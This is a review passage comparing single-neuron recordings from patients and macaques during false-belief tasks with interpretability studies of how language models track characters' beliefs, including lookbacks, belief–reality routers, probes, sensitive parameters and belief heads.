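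Patients listened to recorded stories of about eight seconds, each followed by a question of about two seconds, and answered aloud. In one story, you and Tom see a jar on a table, Tom leaves, and you move the jar to a cupboard. The question is where Tom thinks the jar is. In the true-belief version, you open the jar after Tom leaves but don't move it. In a "physical" version, the question is where the jar is in a picture taken before you moved it, as in the photograph stories used in brain scanning.

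The researchers varied which question followed a story, so patients couldn't prepare an answer in advance. They also gave the questions without the stories to 14 healthy volunteers, who chose between two answers and were right 52% of the time. The wording of the questions therefore didn't give the answers away.

For each neuron, the researchers measured the firing rate over one second, starting 200 milliseconds after the question began. They trained a classifier on 80% of the trials to tell two kinds of story apart, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this 200 times with different splits. This is the same method used to probe language models, applied to one cell at a time.

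### What the neurons distinguished

Of the 212 neurons, 42 (20%) distinguished questions about someone's belief from questions about a physical record such as the photograph, and 49 (23%) distinguished true beliefs from false ones. About five neurons would have passed each test by chance. Together, the 42 neurons identified the kind of trial with 83% accuracy and the 49 with 78% (guessing would give 50%). The researchers picked these neurons for distinguishing the trials, so a random sample of the same size would do worse.

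The result for true and false beliefs is more informative than the result for beliefs and photographs. Questions about beliefs and questions about photographs use different words, so a neuron that responds to a person's name or to "think" could fire differently for the two. Questions about true and false beliefs have identical wording, so any difference in firing must come from the story that the patient has just heard.

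The neurons could still have been responding to a difference in the story's events, since the jar moves in the false-belief version and stays put in the true-belief version. Jamali and colleagues tested this by applying the classifiers trained on true and false beliefs to physical stories in which the photograph was either still accurate or out of date. Accuracy fell to 50%, so the neurons weren't only signalling that something had changed. The researchers also added stories in which Tom leaves but watches through the window as you move the jar, so that his belief is true even though the jar moves as before. The neurons still distinguished these true beliefs from false ones, with 77% accuracy.

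The four additional patients answered questions about their own imagined mistakes. For example, a jar falls to the floor after you leave the kitchen, and the question is where you will expect to find it. Of the 112 neurons, 31 distinguished between one's own true and false beliefs, but the neurons that did so for other people's beliefs were only 49% accurate on these questions.

Jamali and colleagues describe the neurons for other people's beliefs as largely distinct from those for physical records and for one's own beliefs. The counts support a weaker conclusion. In the main task, 49 neurons distinguished true from false beliefs, 46 distinguished accurate from outdated physical records, and 11 did both. If the two properties were unrelated, the expected overlap would be

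$$\frac{49 \times 46}{212} \approx 10.6.$$

So a neuron that responds to whether a belief is true is about as likely as any other to respond to whether a photograph is accurate. The area seems to contain a mixture of signals, some of them in the same cells, and the counts provide no evidence of a separate set of cells reserved for beliefs.

The recordings give limited information about what Tom believes. Of the 49 neurons, 60% distinguished true from false beliefs in stories about what an object was, and 34% did so in stories about where it was. The researchers also sorted the things that characters believed into six groups, including containers, foods and animals. The neurons distinguished one group from the others with 64% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That is far from enough to identify a specific belief such as "on the table". The patient was also about to say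 a word from the same group, so the signal might reflect the coming answer instead of Tom's belief.

The neurons distinguished true from false beliefs more accurately on questions that patients answered correctly (72%) than on questions they got wrong (56%). Average firing was no lower on wrong answers, which makes a general lapse of attention less likely. But a patient who misheard the story would give the wrong answer and show the wrong neural activity regardless of what these neurons do.

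### Where the neurons were

In 2023, the team published a correction. They had reconstructed the recording sites on a standard three-dimensional brain and found that the sites were further back, further to the side and more spread out than the original paper had shown. The sites covered the superior frontal gyrus and part of its border with the middle frontal gyrus.

The correction doesn't change the neurons' responses or any of the percentages above, but it weakens their connection to brain scans. The parts of the dmPFC that respond to mental states in scans generally lie further forward than the recording sites. The team now thinks the neurons probably came from near these regions or from outside them. We therefore can't use the recordings to determine what neurons inside the dmPFC part of the mentalizing network do, and the same caution applies to the group's later comparison of these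 neurons with units in language models.

The correction also suggests that the recorded neurons may be more central to performing the task than the regions found in scans, because the neurons' accuracy varied with the patients' accuracy. This is speculative without recordings from the more forward regions during the same task, since neurons there might vary with performance just as much.

### Judging why people act

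In *Domain-specific representation of social inference by neurons*, Cao, Dubois and colleagues (2024) recorded 726 neurons in 14 neurosurgical patients while the patients made judgements about photographs. Of these neurons, 236 were in the amygdala and 158 in the hippocampus, both in the medial temporal lobe. The other 332 were in two medial frontal areas, with 141 in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and 191 in the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA), which helps control actions.

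The patients saw the same pictures with two types of question, so the pictures couldn't explain a difference in activity between the two. A "why" question might be whether the person in the picture is admiring someone, and a "how" question whether the person is looking to the side. After the researchers excluded cells that rarely fired, 18% of the medial frontal neurons and 13% of the medial temporal neurons distinguished the two types of question. Classifiers using all the neurons in an area identified the type of question correctly 86% of the time for the medial frontal area and 74% for the medial temporal area.

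The questions came in blocks of one type, and the classifiers could identify the type even before a picture appeared. Some of the activity must therefore reflect preparation for a type of question rather than a conclusion about the person shown. "Why" questions were also harder, taking patients 0.77 seconds to answer, compared with 0.68 seconds for "how" questions. The results were similar when the researchers adjusted for response time.

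To test whether the signal was the same for different kinds of picture, Cao and colleagues then trained classifiers on pictures of faces and tested them on pictures of hands, and vice versa.

| Training and test pictures | Medial frontal accuracy | Medial temporal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, then other faces | 89% | 84% |
| Hands, then other hands | 86% | 68% |
| Faces, then hands | 68% | 53% |
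| Hands, then faces | 67% | 53% |
| Faces, then natural scenes | 50% | 50% |
| Hands, then natural scenes | 50% | 50% |

The medial frontal signal partly carried over between faces and hands, but the medial temporal signal didn't. Neither carried over to scenes without people, where a "why" question might be whether a thunderstorm caused what the picture shows, although classifiers trained on the scenes themselves reached 69% accuracy in the medial frontal areas and 64% in the medial temporal lobe. The frontal neurons are therefore unlikely to signal simply that a question is about causes.

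These findings support the idea that some frontal neurons handle judgements about people in a fairly general way, but they don't concern beliefs that conflict with reality. The story about Tom requires a patient to keep two versions of events apart, while deciding that someone looks admiring does not.

### Experiments on macaques

Researchers can record and intervene much more freely in monkeys than in humans. Isoda and Noritake (2013), in *What makes the dorsomedial frontal cortex active during reading the mental states*, review experiments in which two macaques sat face to face and took turns choosing between a yellow and a green button. Some neurons fired only when the partner acted. These were more common in the pre-SMA and the cortex just in front of it, while neurons that fired only for the monkey's own actions were more common lower down, around the cingulate sulcus. A correct choice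 earned both monkeys the same reward, so expected reward can't explain why these neurons fired for one monkey's actions and not the other's.

Distinguishing a partner's action from one's own is useful for reasoning about minds, but it is far from representing a belief. Isoda and Noritake also list functions of this part of the brain that false-belief tasks require, including suppressing a habitual response and predicting under uncertainty. Nearby neurons also have entirely non-social functions. In *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, monkeys had to intercept a moving ball, and the pattern of activity in this area followed the ball's position even while it was out of sight.

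Hayashi, Akikawa and colleagues (2020), in *Macaques Exhibit Implicit Gaze Bias Anticipating Others’ False-Belief-Driven Actions*, came closest to testing whether a brain area is necessary for false-belief reasoning in monkeys. Eight Japanese macaques watched films with the same basic plot. A man sees an object go into one of two boxes and then disappears from view. While he is away, the object moves to the other box and then leaves the scene. When the man returned, the monkeys tended to look first at the box where he should expect the object to be, and they looked at it longer. The object was in neither box, so they weren't simply looking at the object.

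The researchers then injected a virus into the medial prefrontal cortex of five monkeys. The virus made neurons there produce an artificial receptor, and a drug that binds to this receptor reduced the neurons' activity. With the neurons suppressed, the monkeys no longer favoured the box where the man should expect the object. They did favour it when they received the drug but lacked the receptor, and when they had the receptor but received only salt water. The suppressed monkeys could still follow moving objects and remember where a target had gone.

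The statistical evidence for this causal effect is weaker than that summary suggests. A preference can be significant in one condition and not in another without differing significantly between the two. Hayashi and colleagues tested that difference directly. For the monkeys' first look, suppression differed significantly from the drug-only control (p = 0.036, in four monkeys), but the comparison with all three control conditions combined narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.051). For looking time, neither comparison was significant (p = 0.19 and p = 0.15). Each monkey saw only six films while its neurons were suppressed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference or exaggerated one.

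Researchers also disagree about whether macaques represent false beliefs. Marticorena, Ruiz and colleagues (2011), in *Monkeys represent others’ knowledge but not their beliefs*, and Martin and Santos (2013), in *The Origins of Belief Representation*, found no sign that rhesus macaques do. They used a different test, which measures whether monkeys look longer when someone acts unexpectedly. Hayashi and colleagues reply that monkeys might find both of the person's possible actions surprising, and that more than half of the monkeys in the earlier experiments lost interest. But researchers have repeatedly failed to replicate in humans the tests based on where a viewer looks in advance.

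A monkey could also pass with a simple rule, such as "people search where they last saw the thing", without representing a belief. Hayashi and colleagues answer this with an experiment in which apes first learned from their own experience whether a barrier was see-through, then used that knowledge to predict where someone would look. The rule would have to include what the person could see through the barrier. But nobody gave this test to the macaques in the silencing experiment, so they may have used the simpler rule.

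If macaques do represent false beliefs, the experiment would be good evidence that their medial prefrontal cortex helps guide where they look. It would be much weaker evidence about how Jamali's patients produced their spoken answers, especially since the medial prefrontal cortex and the TPJ are both greatly expanded in humans compared with macaques.

### The missing measurements

A circuit-level account would have to identify which cells keep track of what Tom saw and which cells they send signals to, and show what happens to the answer when those signals stop. This would require several measurements that these experiments don't provide.

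None of the studies described here recorded single neurons across the network at the same time. Jamali and colleagues recorded about 12 neurons per session, all from one part of the frontal lobe, and none of the human single-neuron studies described here includes the TPJ. To calculate what the neurons could do together, Jamali and colleagues combined cells from different patients and matched up trials of the same kind. They call the resulting accuracy a lower bound because it ignores how neurons vary together, but it may not be one, since shared fluctuations can also reduce the information that a group of neurons carries. More importantly, matched-up trials can't show whether activity in one region leads to activity in another when somebody answers a particular question. Tan and colleagues recorded from several regions at once, but each electrode combined the activity of many cells.

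Researchers would also need to know how the recorded cells connect. An electrode records when a cell fires, but not where its input comes from or which cells receive its output. Ninomiya, Noritake and colleagues found in *A causal role for frontal cortico-cortical coordination in social action monitoring* that a macaque's medial prefrontal cortex needs input from the ventral premotor cortex, an area involved in planning movements, to monitor another monkey's actions. That establishes the role of one pathway between two areas in a simpler task. The corresponding pathways for human belief reasoning are unknown, as are the connections between individual belief-sensitive neurons.

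The third gap is that nobody has selectively silenced belief-related neurons in people. Hayashi and colleagues' method requires injecting a virus into the brain, which researchers can't do to a person just for an experiment. Lesions and magnetic stimulation are far less precise. Even in the macaques, the drug suppressed neurons whether or not they had anything to do with beliefs. The closest equivalent of removing a few chosen units from a language model would be to silence only the 49 neurons that distinguished true from false beliefs and see whether the patient starts answering "the cupboard".

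### Why a belief-sensitive neuron doesn't reveal the algorithm

Suppose researchers had all these measurements. They would still need an algorithm to test, and they haven't agreed on one. Someone could work out where Tom thinks the jar is in at least three ways:

- Keep a separate record of the world as Tom has seen it, and update it only when he is watching.
- Keep a single record of events that includes who saw each one, and search it for the last relevant event that Tom saw when the question comes.
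- Start from where the jar is now, check whether Tom missed a move, and undo the move if he did.

All three procedures give "the table" when Tom is away and "the cupboard" when he watches through the window. All three could also produce a neuron that fires more for false beliefs than for true ones. With separate records, the neuron might register a mismatch between Tom's record and reality. With a single record, it might mark an event that Tom missed, and in the third procedure it might trigger the undoing. It might even act after the answer is settled, by helping to suppress the competing answer "the cupboard".

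Jamali and colleagues' controls rule out several simpler explanations, including that the neurons respond to any moved object or any outdated record. The controls can't distinguish between these three procedures, because all three classify the same beliefs as false. A classifier that decodes whether a belief is true from a neuron's activity has the same limitation as a probe in a language model.

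The procedures should differ in timing. If people keep a separate record for Tom, neurons that carry it should respond differently as soon as the jar moves, depending on whether he is watching. If people search a shared record, the difference might appear only after the question. Undoing moves should take longer when Tom has missed several, whereas a separate record would need no extra time. The main analyses by Jamali and colleagues cover roughly the first second after the question begins. Testing these predictions would also require tracking the neurons' activity during the story and varying how many moves Tom misses.

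## Establishing the model's mechanism for tracking beliefs

Recordings from people can't yet show which of the three procedures someone uses to work out where Tom thinks the jar is. In a language model, researchers can test such procedures directly by copying an intermediate result from one story into another. But they first have to show that the model answers from the character's belief, because a model that gets the right answer some other way has no belief-tracking mechanism to find.

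### Ruling out shortcuts

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) recount how researchers came to distrust the standard tests. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT models solved false-belief tasks about as often as young children do. Tomer Ullman (2023) showed that performance collapsed after changes to the stories that wouldn't alter a person's answer, and Natalie Shapira and her co-authors (2024) reached a similar conclusion from broader stress tests. Both attributed the results to shortcuts. Those models are now long out of date, but shortcuts remain a problem for anyone writing a new test.

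One shortcut is to copy the only colour a story mentions. Another is to repeat whichever candidate came last. Steele and colleagues wrote stories in which neither shortcut is reliable. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model must say what colour Carol thinks the cup is. Because the story contains both colours, copying gives the right answer only half the time. To check for recency, the researchers also varied whether the painter Carol sees goes first or last, and compared accuracy for the two orders.

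Qwen2.5-3B, which has three billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts), answered 87% of these questions correctly overall, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the two orders. All three models of this size failed the test, while three models with about seven billion parameters passed it in either order. In the copying control, on harder questions about what one character thinks another believes, a three-billion-parameter model scored 28% when the story contained two colours and 94% when it contained one.

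In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) applied similar controls to 41 open models. They used 12 scenarios, each in 16 versions that varied whether the character sees the object move, which location comes first in the text and which comes last. Every passage mentions each location twice. They measured the probability each model assigned to each location as the next word, rather than asking for an answer.

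In 14 of the 41 models, the character's knowledge significantly shifted these probabilities, always in the right direction. A model can show such a shift and still do no better than guessing, for example if it always gives the second location the higher probability, but by a smaller margin when the character was absent. Average accuracy was 56%, and the best models reached 74.5%, compared with about 83% for people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The gap between models and people may not hold for stronger systems, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors on Steele and colleagues' simpler question about what Carol thinks.

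### How a model looks up what a character knows

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes a query from the later token and a key from each earlier token, and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys best match the query.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found that models use attention in a way that resembles a cloakroom ticket. One half of the ticket stays with the coat and the other goes with its owner, and matching the halves retrieves the coat. In the model, one copy of a marker (the *address*) sits beside some useful information (the *payload*), while another copy (the *pointer*) travels to a later token. The lookup works when

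$$(W_Q\, p)\cdot(W_K\, a)$$

is large, where $p$ is the pointer, $a$ is the address, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices with which a head turns activity into queries and keys. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback.

Their stories follow a template. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to their account, Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, answers as follows:

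1. It marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. The markers for Carla and the cup are present at their own words in layers 20 to 34.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the markers for Carla and the cup beside a marker for the drink, "second". Interventions locate this combination in layers 33 to 38.
3. When the question names Carla and the cup, copies of their markers reach the last token. Attention matches them to the copies stored at "coffee" and retrieves the marker "second drink", which the last token carries in layers 34 to 52.
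4. That marker now serves as a pointer itself. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses it to retrieve the word "coffee".

The best evidence for this account comes from an interchange intervention on the last step. Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story that introduces the characters and objects in the opposite order and uses new drinks. Carla now comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the right answer is "tea" and the marker should be "first drink". They then copied the model's activity at the last token of this story into its run on the original story.

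When they copied the activity after layer 56, the model output "tea" in all 80 cases, so by that point the activity contains the drink itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model output "beer", which is the wrong answer to the original question and doesn't appear in the second story. The copied activity must have carried something like "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. It is hard to think of a shortcut that would produce this answer.

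Prakash and colleagues also tested stories that say Bob can see Carla. The model should then answer "coffee" instead of "unknown" when asked what Bob believes the cup contains. The researchers copied activity from a story in which one character can see the other into one in which he can't. Copying it at the sentence about seeing changed the answer when done in layers 10 to 23, and copying it at the question and answer tokens changed the answer when done after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when they copied both. A lookback predicts this, because a new pointer doesn't match an old address. The researchers are less sure what the model retrieves in this step. Their initial evidence suggests that it is the marker for the character being watched, but stories with only two characters can't settle this.

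Of the three procedures for the jar story, this mechanism looks most like keeping a single record of events and searching it when the question comes. Researchers could look for signs of the same procedure in people. But the restaurant stories are a weak test of the alternatives, because each container is filled once and nobody's belief becomes untrue. Bob either knows what is in the cup or doesn't, whereas Nadia is wrong about her keys. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism carries over to BigToM, a set of stories that does include false beliefs, but the layer-by-layer account is based on template stories whose questions the model had already answered correctly.

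### Separating belief from reality

Steele and colleagues start with a conflict between belief and reality, which the restaurant stories lack. For example, a text says that a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue. A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". It must somehow keep the two colours separate, and the researchers wanted to know where in the model this happens.

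They looked for the answer with distributed alignment search, a method that Atticus Geiger and others developed from the interchange intervention. An ordinary interchange intervention copies all the activity at some location, which may hold many kinds of information at once. A single unit is often too small a target, because models spread information across many units. Distributed alignment search instead looks for a *subspace*, a small set of directions in the model's activity, that carries the content in question. If $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{source}}$ are the activity at the same location in two runs, the intervention replaces the first with

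$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + R^{\top}R\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

In this study, the rows of $R$ are eight perpendicular directions of length one. The formula exchanges the activity along those directions and leaves the other thousands of dimensions unchanged. Training adjusts $R$ until the exchange changes the answer as predicted, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. The researchers then test the trained $R$ on examples they didn't use for training.

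In the cup example, Anna believes the cup is blue in the base text and red in the source text. Given the base text and asked what Anna thinks, the model answers "blue". The researchers run the model on both texts and replace the eight-dimensional slice in the base run with the corresponding slice from the source run. The model then answers "red", although the base text is unchanged.

The slice controls the colour in the answer, but it might hold any colour that the text gives the cup rather than Anna's belief in particular. To test this, Steele and colleagues trained a subspace on one kind of question and used it to change answers to another. They report the transfer as a fraction, where 1 means that the subspace controls the second kind of answer as fully as the first. They did the same for beliefs that the text states and beliefs that the model has to infer from what a character saw.

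| Trained on, then tested on | Model | Transfer | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated and inferred beliefs, in both directions | Base models | 0.74–0.97 | 0 |
| Stated beliefs, then inferred beliefs | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0 |
| Inferred beliefs, then stated beliefs | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.89 | 0 |
| Belief and reality, in both directions | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Belief and reality, in both directions | Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.03 |
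| Belief and reality, in both directions | OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 | 0.03 |

A subspace trained only on Anna's beliefs can therefore change the model's answers about the real cup almost as well. The researchers call this subspace a *value slot* because it holds a colour without marking whose view it represents.

Stated and inferred beliefs reach the slot by different routes. When the researchers changed which painter a character saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about an inferred belief 99% of the time. Adding a sentence about who saw what never changed its answer about a stated belief. Steele and colleagues think the inferred colour reaches the slot by a lookback, but they didn't trace that step inside their models. They showed only that the answer depends on what the character saw.

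The slot doesn't separate belief from reality, so something else must. Steele and colleagues found it at the last token of the question. They took a text about a different object in a third colour, such as one in which somebody believes a hat is green, and copied a slice from that position into the unfinished sentence "The cup is". The model usually completes that sentence with the real colour, red. After the intervention it answered "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, and never "green". The slice must therefore carry an instruction to report the belief, but no particular colour. The researchers call this a *router*.

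A second router does the reverse and makes the model report reality. Each router worked on all 90 test items in each of the three main models. Using one router for the other's job recovered at most 16% of the effect in those models, and up to 28% in additional runs with Qwen. The researchers had set 30% as the acceptable limit before they tested Mistral and OLMo-2, where the figure was close to zero. Those two models are a cleaner test than Qwen, because the researchers had already studied Qwen when they set the limit and its result came close to it.

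Pasted activity can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, so Steele and colleagues also deleted the router's directions during ordinary runs. In OLMo-2-7B, correct answers about belief fell from 96% to zero and correct answers about reality from 100% to 2%. In Qwen2.5-7B, they fell from 60% to zero and from 77% to 2%. Deleting eight random directions had little effect. This is good evidence that both models depend on these directions, although Qwen was unreliable even before the deletion and met the researchers' accuracy requirements on only one of five sets of items. Steele and colleagues also checked whether the belief router leaves answers unchanged when they should stay the same. Qwen failed this check, and the result for Mistral was uninformative.

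The study also shows why probes aren't enough. The part that determines whose view the model reports was at the question, and exchanging the value slot at the colour word changed answers about belief and reality alike. Yet a probe trained on activity at the colour word could tell with 100% accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality, so someone with only that result might have placed the separation at that word.

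These findings all concern how the model completes a sentence with a colour. Steele and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses Anna's belief to predict what she will do, which is a large part of what people use beliefs for.

### Probes, sensitive parameters and belief heads

Other researchers have looked for beliefs in models with different tools, and their findings are harder to interpret. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of the BigToM stories they used, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains and used the probes to predict whether it was true in reality and whether Noor would think it true.

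Many heads carried enough information to answer the question about reality. For Noor's belief, most heads did no better than guessing, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. This kind of probe couldn't identify Noor's belief from a list of the words in the story, because the right answer depends on the combination of which milk the statement names and whether Noor saw the swap.

Yet Mistral mostly failed to use this information on false-belief questions, answering only 33% correctly, compared with 95% of the true-belief ones. Zhu and colleagues then pushed the heads' activity towards the combination "true for Noor, false in reality". Accuracy on false beliefs rose to 66%, while accuracy on true beliefs fell to 85%. Pushing in a random direction or along the direction for Noor's belief alone had no effect. So activity that a probe can read may have no influence on the answer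 unless it is combined with something else.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked at parameters instead of activity. They estimated how much changing each parameter would increase the error on false-belief tasks, then excluded any parameter that mattered greatly for predicting ordinary text. Replacing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters, chosen this way, with average values reduced its score on a set of false-belief stories and controls. The largest drop was in Qwen2.5-7B, from 67% to 43%. Random changes of the same kind had no such effect.

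The work appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in August 2025, according to the Stevens Institute of Technology, whose researchers took part. One of them says that models use patterns for tracking word positions to form internal "beliefs". The experiments support the more modest claim that the sensitive parameters affect rotary positional encoding, a common way of representing the distance between tokens in attention. Changing these parameters also made the models worse at repeating a passage word for word, and made most of them worse at MMLU, a general knowledge test. A model that can't keep track of word positions will struggle with many tasks, including false-belief stories.

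The scores also need careful interpretation. The researchers tried a range of sizes for the set of changed parameters and reported the one that lowered scores most, which exaggerates the effect. The overall score also averages false-belief stories with controls. In Llama-3-8B, false-belief accuracy fell from 66% to 32% on one type of story and from 48% to 20% on the other. But in the version of that model trained to follow instructions, accuracy on the first type rose from 87.5% to 96%. Its overall score fell mainly because it did worse when somebody had told the character the truth, so the model had become more likely to attribute false beliefs whether or not the story justified them.

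The most recent claim comes from *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which describes AI agents that propose hypotheses about models, run the experiments and check the results. In August 2026, the team reported that these agents had found "belief heads" in Pythia-1B, a small model whose developers released copies from throughout its training. The agents used questions in which a stated belief conflicted with a fact the model should remember. For instance, James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. The agents asked either where James thinks the final is or where it really is.

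Silencing one attention head in layer 4 reduced accuracy on the first kind of question from 86% to 34%, and left accuracy on the second at 71%. Silencing three later heads reduced accuracy on the second kind from 78% to 21%, while accuracy on the first rose to 100%. Silencing random heads had little effect, and the model's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed in either case.

This is a clean double dissociation, but the two groups of heads may control whether the model copies from the text, rather than track beliefs. The model can answer the question about James by copying "Los Angeles" from the text, but to answer the question about reality, it has to ignore the text and rely on its memory. One head that copies and three that favour memory over copying would produce the same pattern, including the perfect score once nothing counteracted the copying. A story in which the wrong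 city appears without being anyone's belief, for example as a misprint on a poster, would help distinguish the two explanations. So would a question about what James would believe given what he saw, which the model couldn't answer by copying.

### How the accounts fit together

The five studies intervened on different things and explain different parts of the model's behaviour.

| Study | Main models | What the researchers changed | What the result describes |
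|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | Llama-3-70B | Activity copied between matched stories | The steps that retrieve an answer |
| Steele and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B and three 7B models | An eight-dimensional slice of activity | Where a value is held, and where the question selects belief or reality |
| Zhu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Attention heads, pushed along a chosen direction | What information is present, and whether it can sway the answer |
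| Wu and colleagues | Llama and Qwen, 1B to 8B | A tiny fraction of the parameters | Which parameters the score is sensitive to |
| Wang and colleagues | Pythia-1B | Whole attention heads, set to zero | Which heads favour a stated belief or a remembered fact |

The lookback and router accounts fit together best. In both, the model stores what the text says as it reads, without a separate store for each character's view, and does much of the work of choosing the right view after the question arrives. Steele and colleagues suggest that their router may be close to the pointer in a lookback. They haven't yet confirmed this, which would require showing that changing the router changes which earlier tokens attention selects.

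The other similarities are looser. Steele and colleagues use "reality" to mean a colour given in the text, while Wang and colleagues use it to mean a fact learned in training, so the mechanisms for reporting reality could be entirely different. The ordering markers in a lookback and the positional encoding that Wu and colleagues disrupted both concern position, but a marker records, for example, that coffee was the second drink, while the encoding reflects the distance between tokens. Disrupting the encoding would probably interfere with lookbacks, as it would with almost anything that relies on attention. The heads that Zhu and colleagues found may carry the result of a lookback, but nobody has checked.

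### Is any of these "the" belief circuit?

Calling something the circuit for beliefs implies that the model uses it whenever it reasons about beliefs and that what it does is specific to beliefs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, May 2026) tests how well circuits in general meet these two requirements, which it calls consistency and specificity. The paper studies five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks, none of which involves beliefs. The tasks include addition, Boolean logic and school science questions.

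For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani picked out the 10% of components that seemed to contribute most to the answer. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these selections. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B,$$

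the damage from removing its own circuit minus the average damage from removing the other five. A gap near zero means that the circuit matters no more to its own task than the circuits for other tasks do.

Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the layers of units between the attention steps) were consistent. With the main method for finding circuits, a median of 89% of the components selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit. But the average specificity gap was only 0.7 percentage points, so removing the circuit for addition may hurt a model's science answers about as much as removing the circuit for science. Circuits made of individual units inside the MLP blocks were more specific, with a gap of 29 points, but the median overlap fell to 4%. They varied so much between examples that they hardly described the task. A second method for finding circuits produced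 the same contrast.

However, the two methods often disagreed about which components belonged to a circuit, and the choice of method can change the circuit more than the choice of task does. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and blocks overlapped by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the main method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

These results apply most directly to the belief heads, since heads tend to serve many tasks. Comparing them with random heads is a weak test, because most heads matter little for any task. A stronger test would compare them with heads that matter for another task, such as copying a name from a text. Units selected with a localizer borrowed from brain imaging need the same kind of comparison. The sensitive parameters already fail on specificity, because the models' general knowledge and ability to repeat a passage also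 suffered.

Li and Subramani note that their findings apply less directly to interventions on directions in a model's activity, and so less directly to the lookbacks and the router. There is also some evidence that the router is consistent. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router trained on sentences with "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced".

But neither group claims that its mechanism is specific to beliefs. Prakash and colleagues describe the lookback as a general way to retrieve information from a text. Steele and colleagues report finding the same slot and a shared router for counterfactuals, fiction, past times and depictions in a companion study. Photographs are depictions, and the human TPJ responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. If a model uses the same router for both, the router lacks the selectivity for beliefs that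 led researchers to connect the TPJ with them.

The best-supported result is more defensibly described as two claims: Llama-3-70B uses lookbacks to answer questions about who knows what in short stories, and several smaller models use a router to choose between a stated belief and a stated fact. Anyone comparing a model with people could start from these claims, because each specifies steps that a brain may or may not carry out.

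These findings may not describe the most capable systems. Researchers ran all of these interventions on models with public weights, most of which had between one and 14 billion parameters. Prakash and colleagues also studied a 405-billion-parameter model, but it dates from 2024 and is far less capable than the strongest systems of 2026. In Steele and colleagues' tests, the ability to infer a belief from what someone saw appeared between three and seven billion parameters, and the way models do it could change again at larger sizes. Many of the strongest systems also write out their reasoning before they answer. They could keep track of Nadia's belief partly in that text, where an intervention on a single next-word prediction wouldn't detect it.

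## Comparing individual model units with individual neurons

None of the experiments that traced these mechanisms compared a model with brain recordings. Members of the group that recorded from patients in Boston had already tried this. They gave language models nearly the same stories as the patients and looked for units that behaved like the patients' neurons. *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models* (Jamali, Williams and Cai, 2023) reported a "striking resemblance" between the units and the neurons. Far more capable models have since replaced the ones in the study, but it is still worth checking step by step because anyone who matches units with neurons faces the same problems.

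### The experiment

The researchers tested 16 open models from four families (Falcon, LLaMA, Pythia and GPT-2), downloaded in July 2023. They adapted 76 trials from the patients' task and arranged them in pairs, each with a true-belief and a false-belief version of equal length. In one pair, you and Ned photograph an apple on a tree. In the false-belief version, Ned leaves before the wind blows the apple to the ground, so he doesn't know it fell. In the true-belief version, he sees it fall.

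To check first whether the models could do the task, the researchers followed each story with an unfinished sentence, such as "Ned believes that the apple is on the", and compared the probabilities of "tree" and "ground" as the next word. On average, the models were right on 70% of questions about reality, 68% of questions about true beliefs and 52% of questions about false beliefs, where guessing would give 50%. The best model reached 69% on false beliefs. With about 38 false-belief stories, the standard error of a score from guessing is about eight percentage points, so 69% from the best of 16 models is only modest evidence that it could do the task. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in Pythia and the newer Olmo 2 models, which all did best when the character knew what the reader knew.

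For the comparison with neurons, the researchers used the same question wording as with the patients ("Where does Ned believe the apple is?") and recorded every layer's output. They averaged each unit's value over the words of the question to get one number per story. Then they ran a Mann–Whitney U test on each unit, which ranks all the values and checks whether those from one kind of story tend to rank higher. A unit counted as responsive if the p-value was below 0.05, and each model's result was the share of responsive units in its best layer.

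| Group | Share that passed | Share expected by chance at the stated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' neurons | 23% (49 of 212) | 2.5% |
| Falcon-40b, layer 25 | 6.3% | 5% |
| LLaMA-30b, layer 19 | 5.6% | 5% |
| Models with at least 12 billion parameters, average of best layers | 3.9% | 5% |
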